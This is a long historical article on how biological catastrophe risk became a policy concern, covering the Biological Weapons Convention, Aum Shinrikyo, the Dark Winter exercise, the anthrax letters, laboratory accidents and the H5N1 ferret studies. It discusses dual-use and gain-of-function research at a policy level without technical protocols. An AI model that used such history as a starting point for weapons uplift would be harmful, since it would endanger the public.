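# How biological catastrophe risk became a policy concern for AI developers and national security bodies

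## What biological catastrophe means and who first worried about it

A biological catastrophe is an outbreak of disease, or a release of a toxin, that kills or disables far more people than health services can handle. Specialists reserve the term global catastrophic biological risk for the risk of a biological event so large that governments and the private sector together could not control it. The Black Death killed about half of all Europeans within a few years in the mid-1300s. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 1 to 2 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 70 to 150 million people today. Both figures come from *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. COVID-19 killed a smaller share. David Resnik's *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) puts its deaths at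 over seven million, the official count, while CNAS prefers an estimate of nearly 29 million that includes deaths no authority recorded as COVID-19.

Before the 1990s, most people who worked on biological catastrophes were epidemiologists, laboratory safety officers, arms control experts and military scientists. By 2026, legislatures, security services and AI developers also worked on them.

### Where an outbreak can come from

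Most outbreaks start in nature, often when an animal pathogen infects people. SARS, MERS, Ebola, Zika and two strains of influenza caused epidemics in the first two decades of this century, as the World Health Organization (WHO) noted in *Strengthening the Global Architecture for Health Emergency Preparedness, Response and Resilience* (2022).

Outbreaks can be accidental or deliberate. In 1979 anthrax bacteria escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and according to Resnik, nobody verified the real cause for 15 years. In 1984 members of a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

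Neither event came near a catastrophe. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk release could harm only people the spores reached. With a contagious pathogen, the number of victims no longer depends on how much escaped. The most serious worries, whatever their source, therefore concern agents that spread on their own.

Comparing the three sources is partly a matter of judgment. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, argues in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) that laboratory accidents are frequent but usually do limited harm, while misuse is rarer and often more severe. The evidence for any ranking is thin. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) points out that laboratories often have no duty to report accidents, so the known number is probably too low, and that there have been too few large deliberate attacks to support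 a statistical estimate.

### Safety, security and defense

Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release during work with biological agents. Its tools include protective clothing, sealed cabinets, filtered air and training. Biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents and knowledge, and it relies more on vetting staff and protecting information. Biodefense is government preparation for biological attack, for example by stockpiling vaccines or developing sensors.

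In a laboratory, the first two are hard to separate. An inventory of the freezer and a lock on its door will hinder a thief and also keep an untrained student away from a dangerous sample. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) calls the two inseparable, and its definition of biosecurity is somewhat wider than the one above because it includes accidental loss and accidental unauthorized access. In farming and conservation, "biosecurity" instead refers to keeping out invasive species and managing modified organisms.

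Knowledge is harder to protect than stored samples. Dual-use research is meant to help, but its results could also be used to harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes immunity may help someone design a vaccine, but it may also help someone who wants to defeat one. Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits, later became the most disputed example. Many scientists do not notice when their own work is dual-use, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

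Published results are not enough to make a weapon, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. CNAS found that nonstate groups had repeatedly tried biological attacks with limited success, and it names hands-on expertise as one of the barriers. The best-known failure is that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Experts disagree about how reassuring this record is. Some stress the many points at which a weapons project can fail and the absence of a major attack in recent decades. Others answer that researchers have built viruses from commercially available inputs and that the skill required is falling. The later tests of "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available help, are largely an attempt to settle this disagreement by measurement.

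Controlling access to materials is another way to reduce the risk. Companies now make DNA to order, so a customer may be able to obtain part of a pathogen's genome without handling the pathogen. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for danger. Screening is only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks, because a buyer refused by one company can try another.

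### How a response system limits an outbreak

Once an outbreak has begun, its source matters much less, because doctors and health officials need largely the same things whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. The response system is the chain of detection, decision, supplies, care and public cooperation that limits an outbreak. WHO's 2022 paper divides the work in nearly the same way, into surveillance, emergency coordination, access to countermeasures, clinical care and community protection. WHO developed that scheme in response to COVID-19, but the tasks are old, so the chain is just as useful for judging earlier epidemics.

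Detection depends on surveillance, which WHO's *Surveillance* describes as the continuous collection and analysis of health data and their timely delivery to people who can act. For example, a doctor notices an odd cluster of pneumonia, a laboratory identifies the cause, and a report goes to the national authority and abroad. A failure in this process delays the response, and if infections double every three days, a ten-day delay lets an outbreak grow about tenfold. Poor detection also leaves officials unable to tell whether their measures are working.

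Someone must then have the authority and willingness to act on a warning. Officials must decide while the evidence is still weak, and acting causes immediate, visible disruption, such as a closed market or a cancelled flight, while a prevented epidemic goes unseen. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, cover the reporting of health emergencies that could cross borders, but a country that reports one risks losing trade and travel. WHO notes that two expert reviews named this tension as the most important limit on compliance. When officials fail to act on a warning, they waste the days gained by early detection. When national and local authorities decide differently, people receive contradictory instructions.

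The third link is supply, above all of medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment used against an outbreak. Shortages help the disease spread. A nurse without a mask may fall ill, and may infect others first. The pathogen can also keep spreading wherever a vaccine arrives a year late or goes instead to countries that can pay more.

When hospitals run out of beds, staff or oxygen, people die of infections they would have survived with treatment. People with heart attacks or complicated births die too, because they depend on the same wards and nurses. Hospitals with poor infection control can also spread the disease.

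Finally, an effective response depends on public cooperation. Health authorities can recommend isolation, testing and vaccination, but in most cases the public has to carry them out. People who distrust the authorities, or who cannot afford to stay home from work, may hide symptoms or refuse a vaccine. As a result, a country with good laboratories, quick decisions and ample stockpiles can still fail to stop transmission.

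The links in the chain do not operate in a fixed order, and trouble in one often shows up in another. A shortage of tests is a supply failure, for example, but officials first notice it when they cannot tell where the disease is. *How to shore up trust during the “cold-period” between pandemics* (2026) therefore treats WHO's five parts as an interlinked system. That system has been difficult to maintain between emergencies. WHO describes a pattern of "panic and neglect", in which alarm during an epidemic gives way to apathy and underinvestment afterwards.

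### The specialists before the 1990s

People have worried about epidemics for as long as they have written history. Thucydides, who survived the plague of Athens in 430 BCE, recorded its symptoms so that later readers would recognize the disease if it returned. The professional communities that took up this work are much younger, and each took on part of it.

Infectious disease epidemiologists worked mainly on detecting outbreaks. In 1951 the US Communicable Disease Center, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service to train outbreak investigators, partly out of fear of biological attack during the Korean War. The discipline's greatest achievement was the eradication of smallpox, which WHO declared in 1980. The campaign relied heavily on finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people around each one, which required detection, vaccine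 supply and local cooperation to work together.

Laboratory safety began with the first microbiologists. Robert Koch handled dangerous bacteria in a glazed box with oilcloth sleeves for his arms, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (2020), and the first accident in the literature dates from 1893, when a researcher infected himself with the tetanus bacterium. By 1976 the largest survey of laboratory infections had recorded more than 4,000 cases and at least 173 deaths, according to *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (2018). Surveys like this could not measure how dangerous the work was, because nobody knew how many people were doing it.

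The organized biosafety profession in America grew out of the weapons program. Barbeito and Kruse describe the profession's first conference in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*. On April 18, 1955, 14 people from the US Army's three biological warfare laboratories met at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Everyone present needed a secret clearance, and the keynote address was titled "The Role of Safety in the Biological Warfare Effort". Detrick's safety division had 25 to 30 staff, more than any biological safety organization before it.

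These officers learned many practical lessons. After someone at Detrick dropped glass culture dishes and five people became infected with tularemia, a bacterial disease, the safety staff re-enacted the accident with a stand-in organism. Their air samplers picked it up 70 feet away in a hallway, and the laboratory switched to plastic dishes. Detrick's joint study with New York University failed to identify the main causes of laboratory infections and accidents, even though staff cooperated well and knew that nobody would punish them for reporting an exposure. From 1957 the conferences included open sessions, and safety staff from civilian agencies began to attend.

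Molecular biologists came to the subject through their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause harm. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on such experiments, and the following year a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out safety principles. Resnik traces two lasting safety measures to this period. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines requiring the institutions it funded to set up biosafety committees that included outside members. By 1979 the NIH and the CDC had also set out four biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the agent. These rules dealt with accidents and mostly assumed that scientists meant well.

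During the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both studied how to attack with disease and how to protect their own forces against it. The two kinds of work shared buildings, staff and knowledge. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, but defensive research continued. To other governments, a laboratory studying a pathogen for defense can look much like one developing it as a weapon. Arms control experts would soon face this problem when working on a treaty.

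### The Biological Weapons Convention

The first international ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited only the use of biological weapons. States could still research and stockpile them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They must also destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, enforce the ban on their own territory, and not help anyone else obtain such weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in its overview *Biological Weapons Convention*, calls the convention the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and counts 189 states parties.

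The treaty lets members hold pathogens and toxins, which medicine needs, as long as they can justify the types and quantities for protective or other peaceful purposes. It bans no particular microbe, so whether a culture is legal depends on what its owner intends, and the convention created no inspectors to check. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

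Governments have disagreed for decades about whether inspections would help. Sceptics argue that a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, that a small stock is easy to hide or destroy before a visit, and that inspectors could steal commercial or defense secrets. Supporters reply that inspections can be useful without catching every violation, because even a moderate chance of discovery makes a large program riskier to run. The question was still open on December 7, 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group of the treaty's members that the treaty had helped to prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years but had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations are due at a review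 conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had five days of negotiation left to cover seven areas, including verification, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

The treaty's lack of inspectors mattered from the beginning. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official depositaries, signed it and secretly went on developing biological weapons.

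## 1990s to 2004: disease becomes a national security issue

The Soviet program became known largely through defectors. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the agency that ran much of it, moved to the United States in 1992. He described a program with tens of thousands of employees that had prepared smallpox and other agents for use in war. American officials then had to ask whether some of the smallpox virus had reached other governments or terrorists, as Andrew Lakoff recounts in *Unprepared*, his study of how disease became a subject of emergency planning.

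The epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, who had directed WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, thought this quite possible. *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (Henderson, 1998) described Vector, a Siberian site that had once employed 4,000 people in 30 buildings and had housed the smallpox virus. At the time of a visit in autumn 1997, the site was half empty, its handful of guards had gone months without pay, and nobody could say where the scientists had gone.

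In 1995 Iraq's government confirmed that it had filled bombs, rockets and aircraft spray tanks with anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. Henderson wrote in 1998 that the program's workforce and equipment were still intact. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly on the claim that Iraq still had such weapons, but found no stockpile.

In March 1995 the sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the sect had also worked on biological ones. Henderson reported that its arsenal included anthrax cultures, botulinum toxin and drone aircraft with spray tanks, and that members had gone to Zaire in search of Ebola virus. He concluded that even a group with modest funds and basic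 training could develop an effective biological weapon.

### What Aum Shinrikyo actually achieved

The sect's record gives that conclusion little support. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical program because it had killed people, and for years apparently nobody questioned the biological program's staff in detail. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues finally drew on interviews with key members, some on death row, in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012).

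According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect spent heavily and sprayed large volumes of material around Tokyo on several occasions between 1990 and 1993, with no known harm to anyone. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a harmful strain and would probably have failed at later steps anyway. The head of the program had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The sect's leader explained the failure by deciding that Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

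Bleek finds the story only partly reassuring, because much of the sect's trouble came from carelessness that a later group might avoid, and because the sect kept trying after every failure. It is also a single, very odd case. In the 1990s it was good evidence that a private group might want to cause mass death with disease, but poor evidence that such a group could do it. People arguing about AI returned to the case decades later.

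### The campaign to persuade security officials

Henderson was one of a small group of advocates in Washington. The group also included Richard Clarke, who advised Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton on counterterrorism, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, and Tara O'Toole, a physician and former Energy Department official. O'Toole joined the Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, which Henderson founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1998, and later ran it. According to Lakoff, the advocates wanted much more money for medical research and public health, and wanted health agencies to become part of the national security establishment.

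They worried most about smallpox. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and Henderson doubted that more than 10 to 15 percent of the population was still immune. The country nominally held 15 million doses of vaccine, but he thought only about half were usable, and no factory could make more. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus, but Lederberg suspected that many others still had samples from the years when the disease was common.

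Henderson cited Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak to show what a few cases of smallpox could do. A pilgrim returned from Mecca with an undiagnosed fever, and 11 of his visitors and relatives caught smallpox. By the time doctors recognized the disease four weeks after he fell ill, 150 more people had it. The government then vaccinated 20 million people and held about 10,000 in guarded hotels and apartment blocks. The outbreak ended after nine weeks with 175 cases and 35 deaths.

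Henderson said that an attack would be a catastrophe, though Lakoff also quotes him as saying that "the likelihood of an attack is small." This is a reasonable argument for some preparation, but it is much harder to say how much, since nobody could put a number on the probability and officials had other unlikely disasters to prepare for. Bioterrorism competed for their attention with nuclear proliferation, the Y2K computer bug and the rise of China. Many security officials doubted that the threat was credible, and those who accepted it were used to thinking of disease as something no enemy had caused. By then the CDC was giving local health departments $40 million a year to prepare for bioterrorism, which O'Toole and others considered far too little.

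### Dark Winter

The advocates' best-known answer was a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis in which officials talk through their decisions. On June 22 and 23, 2001, twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council during a mock smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. John Hamre, president of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, came up with the exercise. O'Toole and her colleague Tom Inglesby designed it with two analysts from the research institute ANSER, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*.

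Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Lakoff notes that the organizers chose people whose accounts of the exercise other officials would believe. Working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference, and video news reports showed the players how the public was reacting.

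*Dark Winter* (2001), the script of the exercise, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, sets out three council meetings. At the first, set on December 9, 2002, the players learned of 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania. In the scenario, attackers had infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls eight days earlier, but the players did not know how many people had been infected, or where. They had 12 million doses of vaccine, and their advisers offered three options. Vaccinating patients' contacts and essential workers would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three cities would leave 6.1 million, or 1.4 million if some vaccine also went to every state. The players decided to concentrate on contacts and essential workers, and kept some doses back for the military.

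Six days later in the story, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths. Only 1.25 million doses remained, because political pressure had led officials to send vaccine far more widely than the council had planned. Hospital workers stayed home for fear of infection. The fictional governor of Texas used his National Guard to close the border with Oklahoma. Nunn's security advisers urged him to take control of the Texas troops. He later told Congress that he refused because soldiers who believed they were protecting their families might ignore a federal order, and then there would be "pure anarchy".

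By the third meeting, on December 22, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and others in ten foreign countries. A thousand people had died, and reactions to the vaccine accounted for 200 deaths. The vaccine had run out, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. At 100 contacts for each patient, health workers would have had to find 1.6 million people. A final chart projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February, but its numbers were marked "highly speculative". The exercise ended with the epidemic out of control.

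### The choice of transmission rate

The projection depended heavily on the assumption that each patient would infect ten others. Lakoff found that this figure came from the designers' study of 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. They modeled their epidemic on the one in Yugoslavia because its rate of spread would produce a cascading crisis, although, according to Lakoff, it was not the most likely rate.

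If each patient infects ten people, 3,000 cases lead to 3 million new cases in the third round of spread, compared with 81,000 if each patient infects three. The smaller epidemic would still be terrible, but a government might find enough vaccine and hospital beds for it.

The figure of three is also uncertain. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, compares published estimates ranging from 3 to 6.9 and arrives at a figure near the bottom of that range. It also warns against relying on any single number, because outbreaks varied so much with circumstances. The designers could fairly say that nobody had seen smallpox in a population as mobile and poorly vaccinated as that of the United States in 2001. They also wrote that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors", as CIDRAP News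 reported in *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002).

Yugoslavia's rate also came from the period before doctors recognized the outbreak. Once they did, the authorities had enough vaccine for the whole country and stopped the spread within weeks. Dark Winter combined that early rate with a stockpile that could cover about one American in 24. CIDRAP News notes that the players' health advisers still expected to contain the epidemic, and that the 3 million cases were a worst case that assumed no more vaccine and no broad containment measures.

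Such conditions are easily lost when the exercise is retold. When Hamre presented it to a House subcommittee a month later, he said that each patient would "probably" infect ten more. He said the council had been forecasting 300,000 infections within two to three weeks, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2001). But he repeatedly reminded the audience that they were watching a simulation.

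Exercises like this are a good way to find out what officials do not know. Keating admitted afterwards that he had known nothing about a disease that could wreck his state. Players did not know who could close roads or command the National Guard. The dispute over Texas was also instructive, although the designers had scripted its cause. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) concluded that leaders would depend on medical data and advice, that a lack of vaccine would leave them few options, and that they could not end an epidemic without the public's trust. These findings do not depend on how many people each patient is assumed to infect.

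Lakoff points out that no decision open to the players could have averted the disaster, given the scale of the attack, the rate of spread and the supply of vaccine. The result therefore could not show how a real epidemic would end. The exercise also could not show that terrorists could obtain and release smallpox, which many security officials had doubted.

Dark Winter showed its audience one scenario with one outcome. Mathematical models also rest on assumptions, but analysts can vary those assumptions and see how the results change. For example, *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* estimated that an attack on 100 people might require about 9 million vaccine doses if it led to 4,200 cases, with a plausible range from fewer than 15,000 doses to more than 29 million. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* describes this kind of test as valuable because it identifies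 which unknowns matter most.

The exercise was persuasive. Its organizers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and congressional leaders. After the House subcommittee watched the video, its chairman, Christopher Shays, said he had felt as if he were in the middle of a movie. He had asked his staff how the government finally got the epidemic under control, and they told him the government had not done so.

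### The anthrax letters and the money

In autumn 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and members of Congress. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. On October 25, while the investigation was under way, a U.S. Senate hearing opened with a presentation of Dark Winter. Nunn, Hamre and O'Toole were there to testify.

The 2001 anthrax letters proved that a biological attack on American civilians could happen, but they were no evidence that a terrorist group could make a weapon, let alone a contagious one. Many people still took them as confirmation of the advocates' scenarios, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later complained. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge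 him, so the case never went to trial.

Before the Dark Winter exercise, the government had ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine, with delivery due to start in 2004. By March 2002 it had 209 million doses on order, according to CIDRAP News, and officials hoped to stretch the existing vaccine by diluting it. The largest contract, for 155 million doses, cost $428 million. September 11 and the anthrax letters came so soon after Dark Winter that it is impossible to say how much of the increase was due to the exercise, but the advocates did have a specific proposal ready when Congress wanted to act.

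Vaccines against rare weapons agents have almost no commercial market, so companies had little reason to develop them. Project BioShield, which President George W. Bush signed into law in July 2004, was meant to solve this by guaranteeing a buyer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medical countermeasures for a national stockpile. The policy researcher Milton Leitenberg counted $57 billion in authorized spending on prevention and defense against biological weapons in the years after the 2001 anthrax letters, with a further $10 billion a year proposed.

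### The critics and the advocates' reply

Leitenberg became the most persistent critic of this spending. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), he argued that Dark Winter's transmission rate was about three times the historical average. He also objected that Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, gave terrorists a smallpox preparation that neither the American nor the Soviet weapons program had managed to make. He answered O'Toole's claim that bioterrorism was one of the most pressing problems on the planet with "No. Absolutely not." The Carnegie Endowment's review of his work, *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), compared the threat with malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS, which together killed 5 million people a year.

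That comparison is imperfect because past deaths are a poor measure of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. But it does show a drawback of the advocates' success, because health departments and laboratories have a limited number of skilled people. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists complained to the director of the NIH that grants for research on likely weapons agents had risen sharply while grants for other important microbes had fallen. The agency replied that most of the biodefense money was new and had not come out of other research. Even if that is right, new money can still draw scientists away from diseases that kill more people.

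The dispute reached the Senate floor in 2009, when President Barack Obama nominated O'Toole to run science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security. The Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tara Jeanne O'Toole to Be Under Secretary* (2009) shows that Senator Carl Levin accused her of exaggerating to influence policy. He quoted Michael Lane, a former head of the CDC's smallpox eradication program, who called the exercise's transmission rates "improbable" and even "absurd". Anthony Fauci had told Levin that the assumptions were much worse than real life would have been. Fauci is hard to dismiss as an opponent of biodefense, since the institute he directed managed much of the new research money. Senator John McCain raised concerns about O'Toole's unpaid work for an alliance of drug and biotechnology companies that had spent more than $500,000 on lobbying since 2005. She denied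 that her work was lobbying.

The advocates had a good answer to part of this. Henderson had written in 1998 that biological attacks and new natural diseases required the same measures, including better surveillance, more laboratories and more trained epidemiologists. Shays made the same point about influenza in 2001. When critics attacked O'Toole's nomination, her colleagues credited her with helping the country prepare for epidemics such as swine flu, according to Nextgov's *Colleagues mount quick defense for DHS under secretary pick* (2009). The Senate confirmed her.

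Their answer is strongest for money that went to health departments, where the same epidemiologist may investigate anthrax one year and measles the next. It is weaker for stockpiles, because anthrax vaccine does not protect against influenza, and buying it does not give hospitals more beds.

The research money also paid for new laboratories. The United States had five at the highest biosafety level before the 2001 attacks, and by 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 15, including at least one still in planning. The new laboratories gave biodefense scientists more space to study dangerous agents safely, but they also gave more people access to those agents and created more chances for an accident. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from inside a biodefense laboratory.

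## 2003 to 2017: laboratory accidents and enhanced viruses

Soon after the anthrax letters, and long before the FBI named Ivins, government officials said that the sender was probably a microbiologist based in the United States. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, their statements raised serious doubts about whether scientists could be trusted with dangerous agents. If Ivins was guilty, he acted on purpose. Over the next decade and a half, the debate shifted to researchers who meant no harm but might release a pathogen by accident or publish something useful to an attacker.

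### The 1977 influenza

The most serious accident on record may have happened decades earlier. In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in three parts of northern China at almost the same time, then spread around the world. It was mild, with a death rate slightly below that of seasonal influenza, and mainly affected people aged 26 or younger. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, 76 percent of the total, fell ill within nine days.

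The virus was nearly identical to strains that had circulated around 1950 and later disappeared, which explains why older people had some immunity. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, and this one had changed so little in 27 years that it had most likely been stored in a freezer rather than infecting people or animals unnoticed.

Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared three explanations of how the 1977 virus got out. They could not exclude a deliberate release, because the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons program, but they found little sign that the program took influenza seriously as a weapon. A laboratory accident would explain the virus's age and some traits that suggest laboratory handling. WHO rejected that explanation at the time, but it had only the word of the Soviet and Chinese laboratories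 it consulted, which said that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for years. The virus's near-simultaneous appearance in three places is better evidence against a single leak.

Rozo and Gronvall thought a vaccine trial more plausible. Both countries were testing live influenza vaccines, and a swine flu scare in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu told a colleague that the virus came from trials in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1. Later authors still disagree about the origin. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024) accepts either an accident or a vaccine trial, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) treats an accidental release during laboratory work as established.

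In both accounts, scientists working with a stored virus started a worldwide epidemic. Which account is right matters for estimating how often a modern laboratory will fail, because a vaccine trial deliberately gives people the virus, with no sealed cabinet or air filter to contain it.

### SARS infections in laboratories

After the natural SARS epidemic ended in 2003, many laboratories kept samples of the virus. One person caught SARS from laboratory work in Singapore that September, and another in Taiwan in December. Both recovered without infecting anyone else, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004).

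In Beijing, SARS spread beyond the laboratory. In late March 2004 a 26-year-old student fell ill after two weeks at the National Institute of Virology. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to relatives and other contacts. A 31-year-old man from the same laboratory also fell ill. Before doctors suspected SARS, they had treated or assessed patients in open wards at seven hospitals, and two patients had made long train journeys. Beijing's authorities isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people, and the outbreak ended with nine cases.

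Neither laboratory worker had handled live virus, according to CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004). Investigators had serious concerns about how the institute stored and used the virus but never found a specific mistake. Laboratory infections with no identified cause are common. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes routine blood tests that revealed past infections in laboratory workers who had no known accident.

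Contact tracing worked in Beijing partly because people with SARS are not infectious before they have symptoms. Influenza can spread earlier and faster, so a similar delay with a new influenza strain would probably be much harder to correct.

### The federal laboratories in 2014

Three safety lapses at US federal laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. In June, staff at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for research on a faster test. They thought they had killed the bacteria, so they sent samples to laboratories with lighter precautions. On June 13 a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. The CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 employees, none of whom became ill. In his testimony to Congress, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Thomas Frieden said the samples were probably dead after all. He also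 said the staff had no approved written plan and had used a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have done.

The CDC's influenza laboratory had made another mistake in January. A scientist hurrying to a noon meeting spent at most 51 minutes working with a mild bird flu virus and the much more dangerous H5N1, although the recommended procedure takes at least 90. Some H5N1 got into the mild sample, which the CDC then shipped to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where chickens died unexpectedly. That laboratory told the CDC team about the contamination on May 23, but the agency's senior leaders did not learn of it until July 9. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) identified no human exposures, since everyone who handled the sample had followed the precautions that H5N1 requires.

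On July 1 a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus in Maryland found 327 vials from the 1940s to the 1960s in old cardboard boxes. Six were labeled as smallpox virus. Lederberg had suspected that such leftovers existed. The FDA (2016) investigated but could not establish who had made the vials. The agency had not made a complete inventory when smallpox was eradicated or when new federal rules on dangerous agents took effect in 2003.

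None of these incidents made anyone ill. In both CDC cases, staff sent dangerous material to another laboratory because they thought it was harmless, and thicker walls or better airflow would not have prevented that. Frieden admitted that the agency had dealt with similar errors in 2006 and 2009 one by one, without fixing the wider pattern. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, which attributed 69 percent to procedural mistakes.

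### The Fink report and its advisory board

Scientists had meanwhile been discussing how others might misuse their published work. In 2004, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee proposed that the existing biosafety committees at about 400 American institutions should also decide whether to approve seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These included making a vaccine useless and making a pathogen more lethal or more transmissible.

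The committee preferred better communication between scientists and the government to bans on whole fields, and would have left scientists and journals to govern publication themselves. It also saw a problem in the new biodefense money, which, according to the National Research Council, would pay for the sort of research most likely to create severe dual-use dilemmas. The committee thought rules for Americans alone would achieve little because the knowledge and tools had already spread around the world.

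On the committee's advice, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its charter dates from March 4, 2004, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2004). Its first meeting, in June 2005, included a session on how to recognize dual-use research. The board could only advise. It had little practice with hard cases, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* suggests that its members probably did not know what a truly problematic paper would look like until two such papers arrived in 2011.

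### The H5N1 ferret studies

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Some influenza experts thought it would never spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether it could, and which genetic changes surveillance teams should look for. Working separately and in different ways, both groups produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. The viruses needed only a small number of genetic changes to spread this way.

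Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, said he could not think of a scarier pathogen. The board advised both groups to leave out key details of how they had made the viruses. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the board feared that someone could use the details to build a weapon.

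Many scientists objected, and in 2012 the board reversed its position after reviewing revised manuscripts. By then Fouchier was saying that the virus spread less readily than seasonal influenza and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Board member Michael Imperiale complained that the original paper had led the board to believe otherwise.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They defended its safety and importance but acknowledged the intense public debate. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It was voluntary, and the researchers decided when to end it.

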